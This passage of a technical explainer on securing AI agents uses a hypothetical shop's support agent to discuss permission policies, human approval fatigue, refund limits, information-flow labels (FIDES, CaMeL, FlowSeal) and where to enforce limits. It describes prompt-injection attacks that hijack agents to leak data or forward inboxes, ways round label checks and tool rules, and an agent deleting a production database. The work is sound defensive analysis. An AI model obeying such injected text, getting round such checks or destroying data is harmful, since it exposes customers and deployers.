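meaning that the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. Suppose the old rule allows refunds up to $50. A new limit of $30 is a narrowing. A new limit of $80 is an expansion, because it would allow a refund of $60. Progent applies narrowings automatically and sends expansions for approval.

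In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to do what Alice's email with the subject "TODOs for the week" says:

| What the agent has just read | Proposed policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Search for that one email | First policy |
| Alice's list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Also read emails, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
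| The user's Slack name | Send Slack messages only to that name | Narrowing, applied at once |
| An email with hidden instructions to forward the inbox | Also send email, if the injection fools the model | Expansion, which the approver can refuse |

The table below gives the results on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
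| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the first policy. Shi and colleagues obtained the headline figure of 1.0% by approving every expansion, to represent a user who says yes to everything, so it doesn't test the approval step. The 0% figure assumes a reviewer who never grants unrestricted payments and always spots a malicious address. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would have had little to review.

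These figures provide little information about sensitive reads because Shi and colleagues allowed "non-sensitive, read-only tools" for every task through a fixed policy that Progent consults first. If that policy allows a call, Progent never applies the task's own policy to it, so narrowing the task's policy later can't remove the permission. Xu and colleagues also describe Progent as having a list of reads that it always allows. Someone using Progent for the shop could leave read_customer off that list, but the published results don't show how many tasks would then fail or how many more approvals staff would have to give.

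Progent also did badly when Ma and colleagues tested it on AgentDyn. GPT-4o completed 6.7% of ordinary tasks with Progent, against 53.3% without a defence. In their tests on AgentDojo, whose tasks are more predictable, Progent kept most of its usefulness. Ma and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but the gap is large, and one would expect it when the tools a task needs can't be predicted from the request.

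Limits on arguments don't always reduce task completion this much. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed 62.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks under rules about individual actions and arguments, compared with 33.2% under a policy that tracked labels on all the data.

Progent and ROPE both treat the user's request as trusted, but the shop's agent works from tickets. A model that drafted the refund policy from a ticket would be taking instructions from the person requesting the refund. The shop should write its refund rules by hand. Progent supports this through the same kind of fixed policy.

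### How closely people check

Human approval is a useful safeguard only if people read what they are approving. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. But the drop in refusals over a session is hard to explain without fatigue.

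People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. They may have caught more than Anthropic's testers because there were only 18 prompts and each described the action in plain words. Even so, 35% of them let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and 35% let it read private messages.

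Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and 81% of the time they chose "ask", which left the decision until the agent tried to act. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people asked to approve each action. The size of the difference is uncertain because Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

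Professional developers aren't much more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 of them, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents.

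Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still watching. Interrupting helps when a long task is going wrong, but not when a deletion is as fast as the one at PocketOS.

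### Which writes deserve a prompt

A write should require a person's approval if a mistake would do serious damage and be hard to undo, and if no trusted record can show whether the call is correct. If a record can show this, code should decide, because human reviewers get tired.

High-impact writes may be rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. A model made that estimate. About half the calls came from software engineering, so the share for a support agent could be much higher. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests pausing for approval before sensitive operations such as database writes and calls to outside services. An agent that updates a database all day would then produce so many approval prompts that people would stop reading them.

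The approval prompt should show the effect of the call. For a refund, that means the customer, the amount, what the payment record shows and whether staff can still cancel it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may simply be tired. Offering an "always allow" button after the tenth refund would treat those approvals as a lasting preference.

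The right person also has to approve the write. A customer will approve their own refund, so the prompt should go to staff. An approval should cover only the exact order and amount shown on the screen, or the agent could change them afterwards.

### What can be undone

| Mistake | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of the wrong order | Cancel it before it settles, or ask for the money back | The loss, if the customer refuses |
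| Deleted database | Restore a backup | Downtime, and any changes since the backup |
| Leaked password | Change it | Whatever someone did with it first |
| Leaked home address | None | Someone still knows the address |
| Email with a false promise | Send a correction | The customer has read it and may hold the shop to it |

Writes are usually easier to repair than disclosures. The severity scale Anthropic used to grade harmful sessions reflects this. Leaking a company's entire source code scores 10 out of 10, and deleting rows from a production database scores 7.

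But many writes can't be undone either, including emails and public posts. A payment to a fraudster may be unrecoverable within minutes, and deleted data is lost if the backups are deleted too, as nearly happened at PocketOS.

Delaying some of these writes can make them reversible, as Railway's dashboard did with deletions. The shop could hold each refund for a day before paying it. But a delay helps only if someone reviews the pending writes, and just 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

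### Limits for the refund tool

Suppose the shop's agent pays about 15 refunds a day, averaging $45, for a total of $675. The shop can't remove issue_refund without giving that work back to staff, so it sets these rules in code:

- The order must belong to the verified customer on the ticket.
- The payment record must show that the customer paid, and refunds on an order can never add up to more than the payment.
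- The money goes back to the original payment method. The tool has no argument for a different account.
- The agent can refund one order per ticket, up to $80 in total.
- All the agent's refunds together can't exceed $1,000 in any 24 hours.
- Anything outside these limits goes to a member of staff.

The $80 limit applies to the whole order, because otherwise the agent could refund $150 as two payments of $75. Code also has to reserve the money before it pays. Otherwise, two simultaneous refunds of $80 could both go through when only $80 is left in the daily allowance.

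| Limits in place | Largest loss from one hijacked ticket | Largest loss in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything the payment account can pay out | The same |
| $80 per call | $80 for every call the agent makes | No fixed limit |
| $80 per call and $1,000 per day | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| All the rules above | $80 | $1,000 |

With all the rules in place, an attacker would need 13 tickets from customers with genuine paid orders to reach the daily limit. The money would go back to the cards that paid for those orders, so an outsider who hijacked other people's tickets would gain nothing. If nobody noticed for three days, the shop could lose $3,000, so the system should alert staff whenever the total reaches the daily limit. An attacker could also reach the limit on purpose, forcing honest customers to wait for staff.

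The remaining $80 is mostly ordinary fraud. A customer can claim that a working kettle arrived broken, and every record will match. The shop could stop most of these claims by requiring a warehouse scan of the returned kettle before it pays. But this would also make honest customers post a broken kettle back and wait for their money. The shop might reasonably accept the loss on cheap items and require the scan only for expensive ones.

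## Controlling where data can go after it has been read

Suppose Daniel buys a kettle from the shop as a present for Maria. It arrives broken, and Maria writes to the shop. The agent has to open Daniel's order to check the guarantee, so the shop permits that lookup for gifts. The shop also permits the agent to reply to whoever wrote the ticket. Both calls would pass their checks even if the agent's reply gave Maria the home address it read in Daniel's order.

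Neither check could have prevented this alone. The first ran when the agent opened the order, before the reply existed, and the second confirmed only that Maria was the right recipient. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly argues that if a company's agent is allowed to send email at all, injected text can make it put sensitive data in a plausible message. The shop needs a control that tracks data from the record to someone outside the shop.

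### The support agent's exits

| Exit | Who can receive the data | Why a policy might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| send_reply | The customer | The recipient can be right while the content is wrong |
| fetch_url | Whoever runs the web address | It looks like a read |
| search_help | The search supplier, if the shop uses an outside one | The agent writes the query, so the query can contain anything |
| add_note | Everyone who can open the ticket, and any agent that reads it later | It is a low-risk write |
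| The final answer | Everyone who sees it, and any server that supplies an image or link preview in it | It isn't a tool call |

The best-documented way for data to leak is through a web address. In Xu and colleagues' tests, undefended agents made the request that leaked the data in about half of the episodes. Willison adds that a link can leak data even if nothing loads automatically, because the user may click it.

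The note carries a less obvious risk, because it can move data from a guarded record to an unguarded one without the data leaving the shop. Suppose the agent writes Daniel's address in a note on Maria's ticket, where only staff can see it. If read_ticket returns notes along with messages, the agent will find the address there when Maria next writes. The shop lets the agent read that ticket unchecked because Maria wrote it.

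### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A quick test of an agent's design is whether it combines the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the attack. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks, which the vendors mostly fixed by blocking the route for sending data out. People who combine tools themselves have no vendor to do this.

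The trifecta covers only theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers harmful changes. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, which means a person's approval or another reliable check.

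Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The developer could block untrusted input by letting the bot process mail only from trusted senders, or remove its access to private data by running it in a test environment with no real data. To limit external communication, the developer could let the bot send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

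The shop's agent has all three properties and can't do its job without them. Limiting it to trusted recipients wouldn't help much, because the person who wrote the hidden instructions may be the customer waiting for the reply.

An agent can also change its combination during a session. Meta describes a one-way switch in which the agent starts with web access and no internal data (A and C), then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems (A and B). The switch has to be one-way because any text injected from the web stays in the conversation and could lead the agent to send internal data out if it regained the ability to communicate. The shop's agent could look up a manufacturer's recall notice, then lose fetch_url and send_reply before it opens a customer's record. Staff would then have to send the reply.

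Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe". He pointed out that this combination can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, not only private data, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

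Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but it makes B harder to judge. An agent that can call issue_refund has B even if it can't read any customer records, because the payment system is sensitive. Someone who took B to mean only "private data" would wrongly conclude that the agent lacks it.

Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in an answer. An agent like the one at PocketOS could follow the rule by reading only trusted input and still delete the production database by accident. A user may also approve a warning without reading it. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

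### Lockdown Mode

Some products now let users remove most of C. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads web pages only from a cache, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Agent Mode, Deep Research and file downloads, and limits images in answers. Chrome is less strict and restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones.

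Lockdown Mode doesn't keep injected text away from the model. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still distort an answer. The mode doesn't change memory, conversation sharing, or the coding agent Codex's network access, and it doesn't guarantee that data can't leak. Users can also turn it off for a single chat.

In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps stay available. OpenAI's advice to them distinguishes sources of data from exits. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk as an exit, but it can still supply the data an attacker wants. Writing is acceptable only if they are confident that no malicious person can see the effect. By that test, the risk of add_note depends on who can open the ticket, however small the change is.

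Closing exits suits someone who wants to analyse confidential files, but a support agent has to write to customers. The shop therefore needs a way to let some data through an exit and stop the rest.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data, works out labels for derived data, and checks the label before the data moves. The idea comes from military computing. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, started a series of reports that defined security and compromise mathematically. In the third volume, Bell (1974) requires that when a program reads one file while writing to another, the file it writes to must have a security level at least as high as that of the file it reads. A program may read a secret file or write to a public one, but it can't do both at once, because the secret could flow into the public file. Bell exempts "trustworthy"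 programs from this rule, but only after someone has demonstrated that they won't leak.

The Biba model of 1977 reverses this to protect integrity, by preventing untrusted data from flowing up into trusted data. In its strict form, a program can't read anything less trustworthy than itself or modify anything more trustworthy. A looser form, the low-water mark policy, lets a program read anything but lowers its integrity level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. From then on, it can modify only data at that level or below. Reading one piece of untrusted data can therefore stop a program from finishing its work until someone restarts it.

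An agent needs finer labels than "secret" and "public", because Maria and Daniel may each see different records. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label data with the set of people who may read it. If R(x) is the set of permitted readers of x, then anything derived from both x and y has the readers

R(x) ∩ R(y),

meaning only the people who may read both. The agent may send data to a group of recipients only if every one of them is in the data's set of readers.

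### FIDES and CaMeL

Costa and colleagues built these labels into FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. Before a tool call, code checks one or both of two rules, depending on the tool. If the call has serious consequences, the decision to make it must rest on trusted data. If the call sends data out, every recipient must be allowed to read that data.

Under the low-water mark policy, an agent that read a single email from a stranger couldn't take any important action afterwards. FIDES, like Prompt Flow Integrity, avoids this by using placeholders, so the planning model doesn't have to see the untrusted text. The planner can ask a quarantined model, which has no tools, to read the text and answer in a fixed format such as yes or no. Such an answer can't carry an injected instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to see it.

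Google DeepMind's CaMeL also splits the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model plans and a quarantined model turns untrusted content into structured values, such as a client's name. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before seeing any results, whereas FIDES plans one step at a time. An interpreter then runs CaMeL's program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy at each tool call.

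Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

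The ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its checks switched off and none with them on, after the researchers excluded a few cases that AgentDojo had miscounted or that their policies allowed. So hiding the text stopped most attacks, and the checks stopped the rest.

FIDES's result of zero successful attacks depends on labels that a company would find hard to reproduce. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, whereas a company has to predict which fields attackers will use. FIDES did complete more tasks with a stronger model, finishing 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with a weaker model.

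CaMeL is stricter: in a rerun reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent completed 59 and let through 24 attacks. The exact gap is uncertain because *SecureClaw* promotes a rival system and both programs had to be adapted for the test. CaMeL and FIDES can't be ranked from these figures because they were tested in different setups.

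CaMeL makes extra work for developers, who must document the exact format of every tool's output in advance because the program has to process results that the planner hasn't seen (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). *Indirect Prompt Injections* found that CaMeL also uses more computing, with 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

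Planning without seeing the data is even harder when the agent works by clicking and typing on a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for such agents. The adapted agent's plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that a given run never used. With large commercial models, the agent kept at most 57% of the models' usual performance.

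Policy checks account for much of the lost usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes. The paper's own agent, with its checks on, completed about as many of these tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The loss may therefore depend partly on how the agent is designed, although banking is only one of AgentDojo's four areas.

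### Maria's ticket, step by step

Here is how labels like those in FIDES would apply to the broken present. The shop's own instruction to answer the ticket is trusted.

| Step | Who may read the result | Trusted | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Maria's email address from her verified account | Maria and staff | Yes | Sets her as the only recipient |
| Read the ticket | Maria and staff | No | Stores the text and shows the planner a placeholder |
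| Extract the order number | Maria and staff | No | Stores the number |
| Open Daniel's order | Staff | No | Stores the order |
| Ask whether the kettle is under guarantee | Staff | No, but the answer is only yes or no | Shows the planner the answer |
| Draft a reply containing Daniel's address | Staff | No | Refuses to send it to Maria |
| Draft a reply saying that the guarantee is valid | Staff, unless the shop has an exception | No | Sends it if the exception applies |

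Only Daniel and staff may read his order. But the agent found it with a number from Maria's ticket, which only Maria and staff may read. The result therefore has the readers {Daniel, staff} ∩ {Maria, staff} = {staff}. Hidden text in the ticket might cause the quarantined model to copy Daniel's address, but the copy has the same label, so the reply still can't contain it.

The ticket also determines what needs doing, and Foerster and colleagues note that FIDES and CaMeL struggle when untrusted data specifies the steps of the task. The shop could let the quarantined model choose from a fixed list, such as "guarantee question", "refund request" and "send to staff", and write the plan for each by hand. Unusual tickets would go to staff.

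### When labels spread too far

The trace also shows how labels can become too strict. If the agent needs to write to Daniel about his own order, the label blocks the message because Maria's order number influenced the lookup. Each time the agent combines data, the set of permitted readers can shrink, so after a long conversation the agent may be unable to send anything to anyone.

In the FIDES tests, label checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate on Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. FIDES recovered about a third of the loss, but it also restricted itself needlessly. In one task, the agent requested a list of all channels even though the user had already named the channel, which brought untrusted data into its context. Other failures were intentional, because several banking tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, the same behavior an injection relies on.

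Starting a new session for each ticket limits how far restrictions spread. So does labelling individual fields, because an order date with its own label doesn't inherit the restrictions on the address.

### What labels miss

Labelling data doesn't prevent someone from inferring it from the agent's behaviour. If the shop's agent sends a ticket to staff whenever a customer's record contains a fraud warning, the customer can learn about the warning from the delay. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't stop such leaks, and argue that doing so would mean forbidding almost every visible action after a sensitive read.

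CaMeL tries to track some of these indirect flows, but Garby and colleagues found a gap, based on an example from the 1970s. A program could reveal whether a bank balance is above a limit like this:

1. It sets two public variables, P and Q, to true.
2. If the balance is above the limit, it sets P to false.
3. If P is true, it sets Q to false.
4. If Q is true, it sends an email.

If the balance is high, step 2 runs and CaMeL labels P as secret. Step 3 then doesn't run, so Q stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, step 3 sets Q to false and no email goes out. Either way, the recipient learns whether the balance is high, although the email contains nothing secret. CaMeL's planner writes its program before seeing any untrusted text, so an attacker can't simply request this program, but CaMeL's labels don't rule it out.

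### Deciding what may be released

Maria should get an answer about the guarantee, so the shop has to let some information out of a restricted record. Security researchers call this declassification. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* tests a system called FlowSeal that handles it with a separate check. FlowSeal allows the agent to write content c to destination d only if

label(c) ≤ label(d), or declassify(c, d) = SAFE.

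Outsiders have the lowest label, so once the agent has read a sensitive record, it can message an unknown outsider only if the declassification check passes. A separate model performs the check. It receives the protected records and the proposed message, but not the conversation, and returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". Code runs the check even if the agent judges it unnecessary.

The tests of FlowSeal involve attackers who try to trick a personal assistant without injecting any instructions. In one attack, the attacker asks the assistant to fill in its part of a shared page. In another, the attacker sends a list of true and false facts about someone and asks the assistant to delete the mistakes, so that only true facts remain. In a third, the attacker makes the request by email and collects the answer on a shared page. The table compares FlowSeal with a prompt instructing the assistant to verify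 identity and consent.

| Attack | Sensitive items leaked with the prompt | With FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete the mistakes | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Ask by email, collect on a page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared to 44.7% with this prompt and 75.9% with the most useful of the other prompts. It cost $0.109 per run instead of $0.092 and took 37% longer.

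However, the harmless tasks didn't require the assistant to share anything sensitive. A separate test covered cases where the data's owner was willing to consent, so sharing was the right outcome. FlowSeal delivered the data in only 32.7% of these cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences, partly because the assistant asked for consent less often. This test is closer to the shop's work, because a support agent routinely shares personal data with the right person.

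The labels determine when a check happens, but the results also depend heavily on the checking model, which decides what can be sent. When the researchers replaced this model with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. Allowing every unknown recipient instead raised the leak rate on the shared-page attack from 0.5% to 24.9%.

That model can miss a secret that the agent has paraphrased, and it can block a harmless message that only mentions a protected record. The researchers also expect that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look innocent. Even a low error rate matters if attackers can keep trying. The email-and-page attack caused a leak in 2.2% of runs. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.978⁵⁰). Real attempts are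 probably not independent, but the shop should still limit them.

Trusted recipients are another weak point. FlowSeal permits writes to anyone on the owner's trusted list, whatever the message contains. If the shop put Maria on such a list, the agent could send her Daniel's address without a check. The shop should instead approve each recipient only for specific information.

For common questions, the shop can avoid relying on a model's judgement. It can decide in advance that whoever received the present may know the answer from the tool that reports only whether an order is still under guarantee. Code can put that answer into a fixed sentence, so the reply can't include an address. The shop should still limit how many questions one person can ask. A yes or no reveals at most one bit, but the answers to 14 well-chosen questions are enough to find a four-digit code.

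## Enforcing the limits outside the model

The shop now has rules for most of what its support agent does. The agent may open only the record of the customer on the ticket, may refund up to $80 on an order, and may not put Daniel's address in a reply to Maria. The shop still has to decide where to enforce each rule. It could write the rule in the prompt, build it into the tool or the software that runs the agent, or restrict the account or network that the tool uses. This choice affects how much of the rule still holds if hidden text takes over the model.

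### Five places for a limit

| Place | Example at the shop | What holds if the model is manipulated | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Never open another customer's record" | Nothing for certain | Anything, since no code inspects the call |
| Agent framework (the software that runs the agent) | It rejects refunds above $80 | Rules about calls that pass through it | What a program does once the framework has let it start |
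| Tool server | read_customer accepts no customer number | Limits on that server's own tools | Other routes to the same data |
| Credential (the account or key a tool uses) | A database login that can read orders but not payroll | The database refuses everything outside the grant, whichever tool sends the request | Whether the task needs an allowed read, and where the data goes next |
| Operating system or network | The agent's machine can reach only the shop's own servers | The limit also covers scripts and any programs they start | The meaning of allowed traffic, such as whose address an email contains |

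The limits lower in the table are harder to get around but also cruder. A database can't detect that Maria only asked about a guarantee, while the agent framework can at least check which ticket is open. The shop therefore needs limits in several places.

A prompt lowers the risk, as it did in NetInjectBench, but leaves the decision to the model. A rule enforced by a second model can also be lost if it exists only in the conversation. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier (a separate model that reviews proposed actions) blocks code pushes if the user has said "don't push". Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that this instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, and recommends a fixed deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

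*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) compared several kinds of control. The test agent ran on GPT-5.1 and could read and write files, make web requests, start a build pipeline and run shell commands. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without a control and ten times with one.

| What went wrong | Control | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used the shell when it only needed files | Limit the agent to listed tools | 40% | 0% |
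| The agent followed instructions hidden in a repository | Filter the text | 90% | 50% |
| The agent accessed secrets stored in its environment | Remove the secrets | 100% | 0% |
| A pipeline script sent secrets out | Check against a policy | 100% | 0% |

Ten runs is a small sample, but two of the zeros hardly depend on sample size, because an agent can't use a shell it doesn't have or reveal a secret that isn't on the machine. The zero for pipeline scripts is weaker evidence because the check has to recognise a harmful script, and ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. Filtering text was hardest because hidden instructions can look much like the text the task needs. Limiting the tools reduced completed tasks from seven in ten to six.

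### Separate identities for reading and writing

Jarmak's August 2026 monograph, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that an agent work under a read-only identity by default. To write, the agent needs a second identity that covers one named action on one target for a limited time.

The read-only default limits what an agent can change but not what it can disclose, because its output may include anything it can read. Jarmak therefore recommends designing read and write access independently. In one company's account of a year of agent deployments, agents with very narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes do great damage. An agent can instead have broad read access and very little write access. For example, an agent investigating a failed software release might be able to read the logs, the configuration and the running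 version, but not start or reverse a release. If it proposes going back to an earlier version, a person or a policy check authorizes that one operation.

The evidence for this advice is thin, since Jarmak bases it on two accounts from practitioners and knows of no controlled comparison. The argument for narrow write access doesn't depend much on such a comparison, because a database can refuse a write whatever the model attempts. It is harder to decide from anecdotes how much an agent should be allowed to read. The logs in the release example could contain passwords, so the deployer still has to consider who will see the agent's output.

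At the shop, the two identities could work like this:

1. Maria's ticket opens, and the application creates a read identity that covers only her ticket and her record.
2. The agent reads both and proposes a $45 refund on one order.
3. The policy gate checks the proposal against the shop's refund limits.
4. The payment system issues the gate a credential for that order, up to $45, for one use within 60 seconds.
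5. The gate makes the payment and tells the agent whether it succeeded. The credential never enters the conversation.

With 15 refunds a day, write credentials would be valid for at most 15 minutes of the day, compared with 24 hours for a permanent key. A stolen write credential could refund only the order it was issued for. The read identity would still have the same access, so it needs its own limits.

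Many payment and hosting systems can't issue credentials this narrow. Jarmak suggests putting a small service in front of such a system. The service holds the broad key and offers only specific operations, so it needs strong protection. Anything that issues credentials needs it too, since an agent that can get new credentials on request isn't limited by the ones it already has.

Short expiry can also cause double payments. If the connection drops after the gate sends a refund, the gate can't determine whether the customer got the money. It should repeat the request with the same operation number, so the payment system can recognise the repeat and return the first result instead of paying again.

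### What "read-only" leaves readable

In read-only mode, GitHub's MCP server offers the model only tools that don't modify anything, according to the documentation that GitHub (2026) published with version 1.4.0 in June. The agent can still open files in every repository its token can reach, search their code and list the people who work on them. It can also read build logs and alerts about leaked passwords and keys if the deployer has enabled the relevant groups of tools, which are off by default.

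The mode removes tools but doesn't reduce the token's permissions. GitHub lists the same required permission, "repo", for the tool that reads a file and the tool that deletes one. Other software on the machine could therefore still delete files if it obtained the token.

Since December 2025, GitHub (2025) has let deployers narrow an agent's reads by enabling individual tools by name, which they can combine with read-only mode. An agent that sorts bug reports could then read issues without having the tool that opens files. Naming tools also prevents an update from giving the agent a new read tool, which could happen if the deployer enabled a whole group.

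The server's lockdown mode filters untrusted text in public repositories by withholding issues and comments written by people who lack permission to push code. This would probably have stopped the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, which began with a stranger's issue. It would also hide bug reports written by ordinary users, and it leaves private repositories as readable as before.

Supabase, a company that hosts databases, enforces part of its read-only mode in the database itself. Its MCP server runs queries as a database user that can't write, so the database would reject an injected deletion even if the server let the query through. The server also turns off 11 other tools that make changes. But the agent can still query tables, read service logs and open the source code of functions that run on the server. The mode is optional, and the agent can reach every project in the account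 unless the deployer also names one project.

Supabase gives an example close to the shop's situation. A customer submits a ticket with instructions to copy a sensitive table into a reply. A staff member's agent reads the ticket and runs the query with the staff member's permissions. Read-only mode would stop the agent from inserting the reply, but the agent could still read the table into the conversation, and another tool could then send the contents out. Willison made the same point in July 2025, saying that read-only mode removes one way to leak the data but that the remaining risk is "enormous". Supabase tells developers not to connect the server to production data, and to use read-only mode if they must connect it to real data.

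Database roles vary just as much. PostgreSQL, the database that Supabase runs, comes with a role called pg_read_all_data, which can read every table. An administrator can instead limit an account to certain columns or to a view, a saved query that returns part of the data. The shop could create a login that can read order dates and refund status but not addresses. Someone would have to update the login's permissions whenever a task needed another column.

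### What coding agents allow by default

Coding agents are the most widely used agents with access to a whole computer, so their defaults affect many people. Claude Code starts in auto mode for most users on individual and Team plans, and in Manual mode for Enterprise customers and those who pay through an API key. OpenAI's Codex defaults to a mode called workspace-write.

| Action | Claude Code, Manual | Claude Code, auto | Codex, workspace-write |
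|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | No prompt in the working folders | No prompt, except for the first read outside the working folders | Allowed |
| Change files | Asks the user | No prompt for most edits in the working folders; the classifier reviews most others | Allowed in the workspace |
| Use the network | Asks the user | The classifier reviews requests, and its rules allow ordinary lookups | Off for commands |

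All three modes let the agent read project files freely and differ mainly in how they treat the network. OpenAI says Codex limits edits to the workspace by default but mentions no such limit on reading. With the network off, a script that reads a private file can't send it anywhere directly. This fits the earlier rule that reads can go unchecked if every exit has a check, although a connected app can still be an exit. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can ask for approval when an app's tool advertises side effects, so a lookup that advertises none might not trigger a prompt.

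Claude Code's auto mode depends more on judgement. Its classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but Anthropic withholds tool results and the record of which files the agent read. Hostile text in a file therefore can't influence the classifier directly, but the classifier has to judge outgoing requests without access to what the agent has just read. It should catch an obvious password in a web address but might miss an internal project name. Developers can attach notes to a tool's results to give the classifier some of the missing context.

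Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's software can supply a function that decides whether to allow a call, but the software approves file reads in the working folders without calling that function. If the shop put its check on reads there, the check would never run on those files. The shop could cover them with a deny rule or a hook, which is code that runs before each tool call.

Companies can set stricter limits than the defaults. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company configures its Codex agent for its own use. Staff can't choose the mode that removes the sandbox, the barrier that confines the programs the agent runs. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

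### How enforcement fails

A general shell can let an agent bypass limits on its other tools. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that the software recognises. Anthropic warns that the rule doesn't cover a script that opens the file, and that restricting the web-fetching tool doesn't cut off the network if the shell can still reach it. The operating system's sandbox does cover such scripts. The two controls complement each other, because the sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start, while permission rules apply to almost every tool.

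The shop can detect this problem by comparing the agent's log with the operating system and network logs. If those show a file access or web request that matches no call in the agent's log, the agent has a route that the tool rules don't cover. The simplest fix for a support agent is to leave out the shell. Coding agents usually need one, so they need the sandbox.

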